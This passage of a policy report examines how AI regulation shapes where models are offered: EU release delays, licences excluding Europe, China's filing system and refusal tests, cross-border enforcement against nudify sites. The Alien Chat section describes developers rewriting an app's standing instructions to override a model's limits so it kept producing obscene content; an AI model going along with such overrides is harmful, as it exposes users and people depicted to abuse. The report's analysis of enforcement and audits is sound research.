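Britain is a useful comparison because it kept a data protection law much like the EU's after leaving. GovAI's researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. *AI at Risk in the EU* also blames the way EU authorities interpret the GDPR more than its text. Market size can't explain the gap, since the EU is a much larger market and should have received models sooner. However, the difference is only about 15 releases, and Meta's choices could account for a good part of it.

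Claims that regulation delayed or prevented an EU release need some caution. Companies rarely publish their reasoning, and those that oppose a law benefit from blaming it for a delay. News coverage can also name the wrong law. When OpenAI released a ChatGPT feature late in the EU in 2024, the press pointed to the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the ban covers only workplaces and schools, which made the connection doubtful. OpenAI brought the feature to the EU that October.

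*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), a GovAI study, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But only ten months of its eight-year dataset fall under the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking those duties until August 2026, two months after the data end, so the absence of delays is weak evidence of how companies behave under enforcement.

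Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the researchers found no public model that any of the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or UK. They suggest this is because the companies had built up legal teams and had more to gain from selling widely, and because regulators had clarified the data protection rules.

The dataset covers only four American companies, so it excludes Chinese developers, European developers and image generators like those in earlier sections. It also can't capture products that a company abandoned before announcing them anywhere. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should weigh delays when they design AI rules. The figures give some support for that, but they don't measure the value of what the rules protected.

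### Licences that exclude Europe

One of the best-known refusals counted in Meta's high rate came in July 2024, when the company announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and other media as well as text, "but not in the EU". Meta cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. More specifically, Meta said the difficulty was complying with the GDPR, according to a report on Space War, a military news site. The month before, Meta had linked a delay in its European AI upgrades to scrutiny from the Irish data protection authority, according to Taylor Wessing.

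Meta used the licence to restrict some Llama models in the EU because they are open-weight and it had no service there to switch off. The terms for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, grant no rights over the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. People in the EU may still use a product that someone else has built on those models. The Chinese company Tencent went further with several Hunyuan models, whose licences don't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

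These licences deny Europeans legal permission to use a model, but they don't technically prevent it. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them to another site, and a user in Lyon can get the same file as a user in Texas. The lack of permission deters a bank or a car company, whose lawyers read licences, far more than it deters a hobbyist or the anonymous owner of a nudify service. An exclusion therefore mostly removes lawful commercial users, who are also the easiest for European authorities to supervise.

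The exclusion benefits the developer legally because, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds an excluded model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. That company would then have to summarise training data it has never seen. Slaughter and May call a related rule, under which a user of a high-risk system can become its provider, partly a legal fiction because the user may lack the knowledge that a provider's duties require.

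The protection is limited because the guidelines also treat publishing a model in a public repository as a way of placing it on the EU market. If a developer forbids Europeans to download its weights but posts them where they can, a regulator could argue that it has made the model available anyway. No court has settled the point. The developer also loses the Act's partial exemption for open-source models, which requires a licence without such restrictions.

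In effect, an exclusion withdraws a model from Europe only on paper. The developer lets the model circulate there but declines responsibility for it, whereas Civitai turned British visitors away.

### The first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described this as the end of the grace period. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

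GovAI's count stops before this date, and there is no comparable figure for the months since. Anthropic, at least, has continued to prepare new models for Europe. Its list of watermarked models includes releases up to Claude Fable 5.2, and it has promised that any model launched in the EU after 2 August will carry marks from launch. Slaughter and May think the Act could still delay some features, or possibly whole products, partly because some compliance measures have to be built into the model.

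The Commission has begun enforcement by asking providers for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and whether they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

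Counts of public releases now leave out some access problems. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 without releasing it to the general public. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access three months after those partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). GovAI's researchers noted several such limited releases in 2026 and thought American national security concerns, including export controls (covered in a later section), might now be a greater barrier for Europeans than their own regulation.

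The EU has postponed a large part of the Act through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many duties were due to start.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
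| High-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warned companies against treating the postponement as a general pause. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the amendment added prohibitions, including the ban on nudify tools discussed in a later section. The postponement gave companies selling recruitment software sixteen more months to comply but did almost nothing for developers of large language models.

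The delay also postpones the main test of the 2022 prediction, because Siegmann and Anderljung expected the high-risk rules to have the strongest worldwide effect. Until December 2027, those rules don't bind a recruitment software company, so it doesn't yet have to choose between applying them worldwide, applying them only in Europe or avoiding them. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU postponed the rules because the technical standards and official guidance were unfinished. That counts against one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions for a Brussels effect, the EU's capacity to produce well-made regulation.

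## How does China's filing system affect where services are offered?

In China, a company generally needs the government's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, whereas the EU lets a company launch a general-purpose model and checks it afterwards. China's requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. A provider without approval can't lawfully serve the mainland public, so it has to change its product, stay out of the market or look for users abroad.

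### Filing and registration

Article 17 of the Measures applies to public services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Providers of recommendation algorithms have had to file under the same test since March 2022, and providers of synthetic media since January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm guide to China's AI rules.

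Filing works roughly like this:

1. The provider tests its own service, or hires someone to do so, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and an account of its training data.
3. The provincial office reviews the papers, tries the service and passes the case to the national CAC.
4. The CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name and filing number.

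The assessment mostly concerns the model's output. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. It sets pass marks for three sets of questions.

| Questions | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
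| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Out of 300 questions it should answer, the model may therefore refuse no more than 15. Some of these questions concern China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025. It also requires providers to filter illegal content and to make models refuse questions clearly meant to elicit it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

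An application that calls a model someone else has already filed, for example through a programming interface, goes through a lighter process, registering with the local office instead of undergoing the national review. An app built on an unfiled foreign model doesn't qualify. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC also tells both filed and registered services to show users which model they run on and its number.

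Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing has more filed services than any other city, so its office is probably among the quickest. The average may also leave out applicants who gave up.

### What the Measures leave out

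Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. No filing is needed when a university trains a model for research, a bank runs one for its own staff, or a Chinese company offers a product only to users abroad. Developers who sell models to other businesses have a commercial reason to file even where the duty is unclear, because their customers can use the quick registration route only if the underlying model has a filing number.

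The Measures treat foreign services more harshly. If a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese law, Article 20 requires the CAC to have the responsible agencies take "technical measures" against it, which normally means blocking. The Measures apply to anyone who serves people in China but leave Chinese firms free to serve users elsewhere.

### What the totals count

The CAC publishes its running totals every two months or so.

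| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025 and that year's additions, from which the registrations for 2024 are calculated. The August figures come from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), a news brief on the regulator's announcement, and the June totals are calculated by subtracting the July and August additions.

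The pace of new filings has picked up during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert lists 72 for March and April. There were 133 in September and October. Registrations overtook new filings in July and August, and by the autumn local offices were registering 224 applications in two months. More developers seem to be building on models that have already passed review than submitting new ones.

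The table's totals count only successful filings, so they don't measure how well the system works or how open it has become. The CAC publishes no figures for applications it rejected or providers that never applied, and one company can hold several filings. Each total also equals the previous one plus the new entries, so the CAC apparently doesn't subtract services that have closed.

Demand grew almost as quickly as filings. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, according to an official survey reported by Cao (2026). The number of filed services grew by 148% over the same year. Filings could have grown this much even if the regulator had kept its standards unchanged, because many more companies wanted to reach many more people.

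The table also gives no geographic breakdown, except for Beijing. The city had 325 filed services on 28 October 2026, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), about a quarter of the national total. The figures exclude services that Chinese firms offer only abroad, which do not have to file.

### How foreign companies get in

A foreign company can enter the mainland market by replacing its model. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes software for programmers, sells an AI assistant in many countries. A JetBrains notice (2025) lists Alibaba's cloud company as the mainland version's only model supplier. Of the four choices set out earlier, JetBrains chose to split its product.

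Apple took the same course and waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Chinese approval arrived in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as local partners. In October, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that the service had still not reached mainland users. The next day, China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported that Tim Cook had announced the approval. Apple presumably could have moved faster with a less ambitious product, and nobody outside the company and the CAC knows how much of the delay came from the review and how much from the search for a partner. But despite its large sales in China, Apple waited and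 did not try to serve those users from abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, partly because of Chinese law and partly because of their own restrictions. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies controlled by Chinese owners, wherever those companies are based. ChatGPT would therefore remain unavailable in the mainland even if the CAC dropped the filing rule.

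People who want these models can use a VPN and open an account with a foreign phone number and payment card. Others go through resellers, who hold accounts abroad and pass requests along for a fee, so their customers need no VPN and can use local payment methods. There is no reliable count of either group. VPN use is already hard to measure in Britain and America, and it is harder to measure in China, where selling an unauthorised VPN is illegal.

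Resellers also may not deliver the model they advertise. One audit examined 17 such services, not all of them necessarily Chinese, that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Nearly 46% of the connections tested failed a check on whether they were running the advertised model. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Some users who think they have got round the restrictions may be paying foreign-model prices for a cheap open model.

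Officials and lawyers in China worry that foreign software may escape the scrutiny that domestic apps receive, as Cao (2026) notes in *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*. The best-known prosecution so far concerned an app that a Chinese company offered using a foreign model.

### The Alien Chat case

Alien Chat was a companion app from a Shanghai company. Users paid for membership and talked to AI characters, and the company marketed the app to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. It went live in May 2023 and reached the app stores in June, before the CAC issued the Measures. The app ran on a foreign large language model, which neither the Chinese nor the English reports of the judgment name.

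In April 2024, users reported the app and police arrested its developer and its operator. By then it had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 paying members, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees (Cao 2026, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*). That is about 150 yuan ($21) per paying member.

Police experts took a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. They classed 3,618 of the segments, or 29%, as obscene, and those came from 141 of the 150 users.

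The trial court, in Shanghai's Xuhui district, convicted both men in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Prosecutors had charged them with disseminating obscene material, an offense that is hard to apply to private conversations between one person and a machine. The court reasoned instead that the men had produced the material, because they had repeatedly rewritten the app's standing instructions to the model to override its limits, and without those changes the model would not have kept generating such content. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court also cited the Measures for the principle that a provider is responsible for what its service generates.

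The company had neither carried out a security assessment nor filed. One defendant's lawyer argued that the app was already running when the Measures appeared and that a start-up needed time to adapt. The court answered that both men worked in the industry, knew about the Measures and had still done nothing when they were arrested eight months after the Measures took effect.

On appeal, the defence said the changes to the instructions were meant to make the characters livelier, and that foreign models of the time easily produced sexual replies. It asked for experiments to test whether the same instructions would always lead to obscene output. It also argued that private chats harmed nobody. The law professor Yan Erpeng told The Beijing News that the developers had at most helped users make pornography, and questioned why they should be punished when the users had not been charged. The defence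 lawyer thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been enough.

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January and May 2026 and ruled on 3 December. It changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged, according to 刘's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026). The ruling is final. 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) adds that people can no longer download the app.

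The two men were convicted of producing obscene material for profit, which was a crime in China long before chatbots, and their failure to file mattered mainly as evidence of what they knew. Their use of a foreign model was not clearly arbitrage. The CAC did not approve the first Chinese chatbots for general release until the end of August 2023, so in May a small company had few domestic models to choose from. Placing the model offshore did not protect the men, because the company, its staff and its users were all in China.

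The case also shows a weakness in the system. An unfiled app that used a foreign model stayed available for eight months after filing became compulsory and gained thousands of paying customers. Police learned of it because its users complained.

### One version for China, another for abroad

Several large Chinese developers keep separate products for mainland China and for markets abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched its chatbot-building tool Coze abroad with OpenAI's models and then released a mainland edition on its own model. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, offers AI character chat apps called Talkie abroad and Xingye in mainland China. In its prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing, MiniMax reported that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China.

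The Measures allow this because they don't cover services with no public users in China, but it is harder to say whether they caused it. A Chinese company going abroad also needs different app stores, payment systems and languages, has to satisfy foreign data protection law, and may find customers who pay more. For these reasons, it has already spent most of the cost of keeping two versions (D in the last section) before it considers content rules, and can then loosen the filters on the foreign version at almost no extra cost.

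Some companies don't bother. DeepSeek offered one chatbot worldwide, and when it became popular in January 2025, users in Europe and America found that it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Here Chinese content rules reached foreign users through a single global product, much as Anthropic's watermark carried an EU rule to Americans. (DeepSeek's models were also free to download, and a copy on someone else's computer escapes the filters on the company's own site. A later section takes up open-weight models.)

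Services offered abroad are exempt from China's filing rule but not from its criminal law. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has convicted six men who ran an AI image and chat service on an overseas platform, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The leader, a former programmer at a large Chinese games company, got the idea from a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024. The service opened in January 2025, police began investigating that July, and they had caught all six men by the end of September.

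The service had produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Experts examined 12,500 of the stills and all the animations, and found over 9,000 stills and over 5,000 animations obscene. The six defendants received fines and prison terms of between three years and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed.

Their customers had paid $24,000 in total, or $4,000 for each man if they shared it equally and had no expenses. When an operator's staff live under the government that objects to the service, the penalty in the cost condition (F) includes prison, and no plausible revenue from a service this small could make up for that. The newspaper doesn't break down users by country, so this may be an ordinary case of serving the home market from a foreign platform, or a Chinese court may have punished people for selling only to foreigners.

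### Moving the company: Manus

A firm that wanted to escape Chinese law would have to move more than its website. Manus, which makes an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, at first seems to be such a firm. It started in Beijing and became famous in early 2025. In July it announced that it had moved its office to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it and said that Manus would shut down its operations in China, according to Fortune (2026).

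The timing of Manus's move doesn't fit an attempt to avoid content rules. It moved nearly two years after the Measures took effect and three months after Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the move to pressure from the United States, which restricts investment in Chinese AI. Manus also relied on Anthropic's Claude, which it could not lawfully obtain in China. Censorship is a much smaller risk for an AI agent that books travel and writes reports than for a companion app. Of the three kinds of evidence that would show a rule caused a move, only Manus's earlier location is on record.

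Beijing's response concerned technology and ownership, not content. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported. The deal was worth at least $2 billion. Meta and Manus had unwound it by May, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

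The law firm O'Melveny took the order's reference to the Manus "project", rather than to any company, as a sign that officials were looking past the Singapore registration to the underlying Chinese business. In its view, a company that moves abroad remains subject to Chinese scrutiny while its founders, core technology or research still have ties to the mainland. The order gave no reasons, so this is an inference, but a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global similarly argued that some of Manus's technology fell under Chinese export restrictions and that sending data across the border had helped trigger the review.

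The government had leverage because two of the co-founders were reportedly unable to leave China during the inquiry and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Semafor expects Chinese start-ups to keep moving to Singapore and suggests that Manus may merely have handled its move badly, but it also notes that the ruling may persuade investors that a Singapore address no longer frees a company from Beijing. Either way, companies have reason to move earlier and more completely, before they have anything the government wants to keep.

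### Control at home, displacement abroad

Filing may work because the Chinese state controls how people reach a service. It can block foreign sites and order app stores to remove apps. Apple took more than a hundred ChatGPT-style apps off its mainland store in the weeks before the Measures took effect. A provider that refuses to file loses nearly all its mainland users, so q, the share of revenue that blocking would remove, is close to one. For most companies, filing is plainly the better choice. British regulators can't assume that blocking would be nearly as effective, as the figures on VPNs and on sites without age checks showed.

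This seems right for mainstream products. Apple and JetBrains both changed their models to enter the Chinese market, and the number of filed services rose nearly twentyfold in under three years. The explanation is weaker for small apps, as Alien Chat shows, and nobody has counted how many similar apps are running. Older tools were also already producing some of the effects attributed to filing, since China was blocking foreign websites long before chatbots had to be filed.

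The other reading is that the system shifts permissive products to foreign users. Chinese developers can build a companion or an image generator that would fail the assessment and sell it in Jakarta or Los Angeles, where the Measures don't apply. The evidence for this is weaker. MiniMax's revenue and the Yuyao service are consistent with it, but MiniMax had ordinary commercial reasons to sell abroad, and the Yuyao service was tiny and led to imprisonment. To show displacement, researchers would need a list of services that Chinese developers offer only overseas, and a comparison between the kinds of product the assessment restricts heavily and those it barely affects, such as coding tools.

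Both accounts can be true, because one is about what people in China can easily get and the other is about what people elsewhere are offered. The Yuyao judgment suggests that Chinese firms can export a product that mainland censors would not allow, but that if the product is also criminal in China, its makers have to leave the country too.

Displacement is most likely to appear next in companion apps. China added separate rules for them in 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Only one of the 133 filed services on the CAC's list for September and October was a companion app. That may simply be because the category is new. If the number stays low while Chinese developers keep making companion apps, most of those apps will be serving users abroad.

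## Can a government enforce its rules against an operator abroad?

Chinese police could arrest the makers of Alien Chat because both men lived and worked in China. The people who run nudify services rarely live and work where European authorities can arrest them. The EU's ban on nudify systems took effect on 2 December 2026 and, like the rest of the AI Act, applies to providers based abroad. On the ban's first day, researchers could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from inside the EU.

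### What the ban covers

The ban is part of the AI Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

The amendment adds two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it for that purpose.

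Many general image models can produce a nude, so lawmakers had to separate a nudify service from an ordinary photo editor. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment, a provider may not offer a system in the EU if:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

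A safeguard is reasonable if it suits the particular system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. The regulation gives examples such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive use.

A foreign photo-editing site that offers to change people's clothes is illegal in the EU if it has no filter and a plain request for a nude usually works, even if its owner never advertised nudes. The site is probably lawful if a good filter stops nearly every attempt and the owner closes gaps as people report them, although a few users will still get through.

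If someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its protections, the altered version legally counts as a new system and that person is liable for it, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

A service built to make intimate pictures of real people can be lawful only if the people pictured consent. Under the regulation, the provider is expected to collect that consent reliably and be able to prove it.

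The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures that leave the intimate parts hidden, so many of the bikini edits that Grok made in January 2026 would probably have been lawful under it. It also largely doesn't apply to individual users, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A schoolboy who uploads a classmate's photo may break his country's criminal law, but under the AI Act regulators would have to act against the provider.

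Other sites send users to nudify tools without making images themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which link to a nudify tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages too.

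### Who enforces it, and how large a fine can be

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are legal, are responsible for policing most nudify sites. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Köver reports that it received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), Ireland's AI office was five months old when the ban began. Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling said in a press release from Grüne (2026) that Austria had not named an authority.

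The European Commission's AI Office alone handles two groups of systems, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those integrated into very large platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore handles Grok on X, while a national authority handles an anonymous website that runs someone else's model. According to the Commission, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

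For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 of the Act applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat bigger firms. A nudify business with €5 million in yearly sales would therefore risk a fine of at most €350,000, less than four weeks' sales. An operator that hides its accounts might struggle to prove that it qualifies for the lower limit, but few operators are likely to take part in the proceedings and claim it.

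### The first-day audit

The count of nine sites comes from an audit by the publication Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, described in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). On the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked whether the ten most-visited nudify sites opened in Germany and Italy. They also uploaded a lifelike picture of a woman or man who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing a real person without consent.

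No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free. Grüne, summarising the Agora version of the analysis, gives five instead of six. The results cover all ten sites even though the tenth was unreachable that morning, so the researchers probably made some of the uploads before the ban began.

According to Grüne, nine of the ten sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a simple tick box. This was the only sign of a safeguard, and it falls well short of the regulation's standard because the person uploading the photo ticks the box, rather than the person shown in it.

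Mantzarlis cautions that a test with an invented face can't show whether a site could stop a fake nude of a real person. He suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or run lawful tests with real pictures that people donate. The test gives stronger evidence about whether sites check for consent. No one could prove the consent of a person who doesn't exist, so a site that required proof would have had to stop, but eight sites went ahead.

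Indicator and Agora published the same audit, so their reports aren't independent evidence. NewsIreland.EU says that Green MEPs, who campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. But the main finding doesn't depend on judgment, because anyone with a browser can check whether a site opens.

SimilarWeb estimates that the ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. Earlier counts cover different lists of sites, so they can't reliably show whether traffic has risen or fallen. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, which would mean that traffic almost quadrupled in a year. ISD's ten largest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month last winter, which would mean that traffic fell by nearly 30%.

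### The site that disappeared

The one site that appeared to the researchers to be down had terms of service governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. An operator with a company or bank account in an EU country has more to lose from an EU ban than one in Belize or Minsk, so it would make sense for such a site to close first. But a clause in the terms of service is weak evidence of where a business is. ClothOff, for example, named an Estonian company whose owner denied any connection with the site. The site that appeared to be down may also have failed for technical reasons or moved to a new address.

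The other nine were still online that afternoon. The Commission announced no case against any nudify operator on the first day, though it did ask Apple, Google and Meta, under a different law, what they were doing about such tools. Authorities have to investigate before they can fine anyone, so a few days is too short to judge enforcement. But the audit shows that the threat of a fine, public since July, had not persuaded the largest operators to leave or add real safeguards.

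The cost condition suggests why. About a sixth of the ten sites' visits came from the EU. If sales follow visits, the hypothetical business with €5 million in sales earns about €830,000 a year from Europeans. Blocking them would lose all of those sales, while staying would risk a fine of at most €350,000. Even if an authority collected the full fine every year, staying could still be more profitable. To work, the ban therefore needs more than the fine, such as a series of penalties, an order that cuts off European visitors, or prison for someone the authorities can reach.

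### How operators responded elsewhere

Other governments have already moved against individual operators, with varied results.

| Action | Was the operator identified? | Penalty or order | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom against Itai Tech, owner of the nudify site Undress.cc (2025) | Yes | £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for not answering a request for information | Blocked British visitors |
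| Ofcom against AVS Group, owner of 18 pornography sites (2025) | Yes, a company in Belize | £1 million for inadequate age checks and £50,000 for not answering | Had added a check that Ofcom judged too weak |
| Australia's eSafety Commissioner against three nudify sites (2025) | Yes, but not named publicly | Official warning | Withdrew the sites from Australia |
| San Francisco's city attorney against 16 nudify sites (from 2024) | Partly | $100,000 settlement with one American company, Briver | Ten sites offline or closed to Californians by mid-2025 |
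| Italy's data protection authority against ClothOff (2025) | A company name only | Temporary ban on processing Italians' data | Unknown |
| New Jersey teenager against ClothOff (from 2025) | Two alleged operators named | Lawsuit for damages | Defendants abroad and hard to serve |

The Briver settlement is the only entry in which a defendant agreed to pay. Ofcom can announce a fine against a company in Belize without any way to collect it there.

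Regulators did best against companies they could write to. The Australian case concerned three of the world's most widely used nudify services, whose provider is based in the UK, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. A warning was enough to make the provider leave Australia. But Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025) reports that the three sites had only about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, so the provider gave up very little by leaving, much less than the EU is asking nudify operators to give up.

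Most of these successes were also local. A service that blocks Australians or Britons still runs for everyone else, and blocked users can return with a VPN. Ofcom's overall record on pornography is better than the table suggests, since most of the adult sites it investigated added age checks or blocked Britain. But a pornography site can obey an age-check law and keep selling its product, whereas a nudify site that obeys the EU ban has to stop selling nudes of people who haven't consented.

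Italy's order against ClothOff shows how much enforcement depends on the operator's cooperation. The order required ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data, which only ClothOff could do. MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that the Italian authority imposed the order because of the risk to the people depicted, especially minors. More than a year later, nine of the ten largest nudify sites were available in Italy.

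### From a website to a person

To punish an operator who won't cooperate, a government has to find the operator, deliver the legal papers, win a judgment and then have it enforced where the operator or the money is. A private victim has to go through the same steps with less money and no power to investigate.

Identifying the operator is often the hardest step. ISD could name few of the companies behind the sites it studied, and some of those names may be false. Authorities can do better than researchers because they can demand records from registrars, payment firms and email providers in their own country. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco writing in a personal capacity, nonetheless lists identifying operators as a major practical obstacle in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026), along with how easily new platforms can start.

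The next step is to deliver the papers, which is known as service. Most countries that trade widely, including Belarus, belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which a court sends documents to a central authority in the defendant's country for delivery. This can take months, and the authority may refuse if it thinks delivery would infringe the country's sovereignty or security. American federal judges can allow other methods, including email, if no treaty forbids them, but a foreign court may later refuse to enforce the judgment because the defendant never received proper notice.

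Winning a judgment against an operator abroad can be easy. The court must first find that it has power over the operator, for example because the site sold images to people in its territory. If the operator doesn't appear, the judge can rule without hearing a defence. This is called a default judgment, and it is the most likely outcome against an operator who hopes to remain anonymous.

### Recognition abroad

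A default judgment often cannot be enforced where the operator lives. The United States has no treaty in force with any country on recognising court judgments, so enforcement abroad depends on each country's own law. Courts in England and the British Virgin Islands follow the traditional common law rule that a foreign judgment binds a defendant only if that person was present in the foreign country or accepted its court's authority. A company that never had an office in New Jersey and ignored the case there meets neither condition, so ignoring the lawsuit may be its best defence.

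Judgments are much easier to enforce across borders within the EU. If a German victim wins damages from an Estonian company, Estonian authorities must normally enforce the award without a new trial. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 partly replaces the rules between the EU and Britain that Brexit ended, but it excludes privacy and defamation cases. A claim over a fake nude could easily count as one of these.

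Regulators' fines are harder to enforce abroad than damages. Courts have long refused to collect another state's penalties because they consider punishment a matter for the state whose law the defendant broke. The model statute that most American states use for recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines for the same reason. Ofcom can recover a fine from assets in Britain, and an EU authority from assets in the EU, but neither can normally get an American court to collect it.

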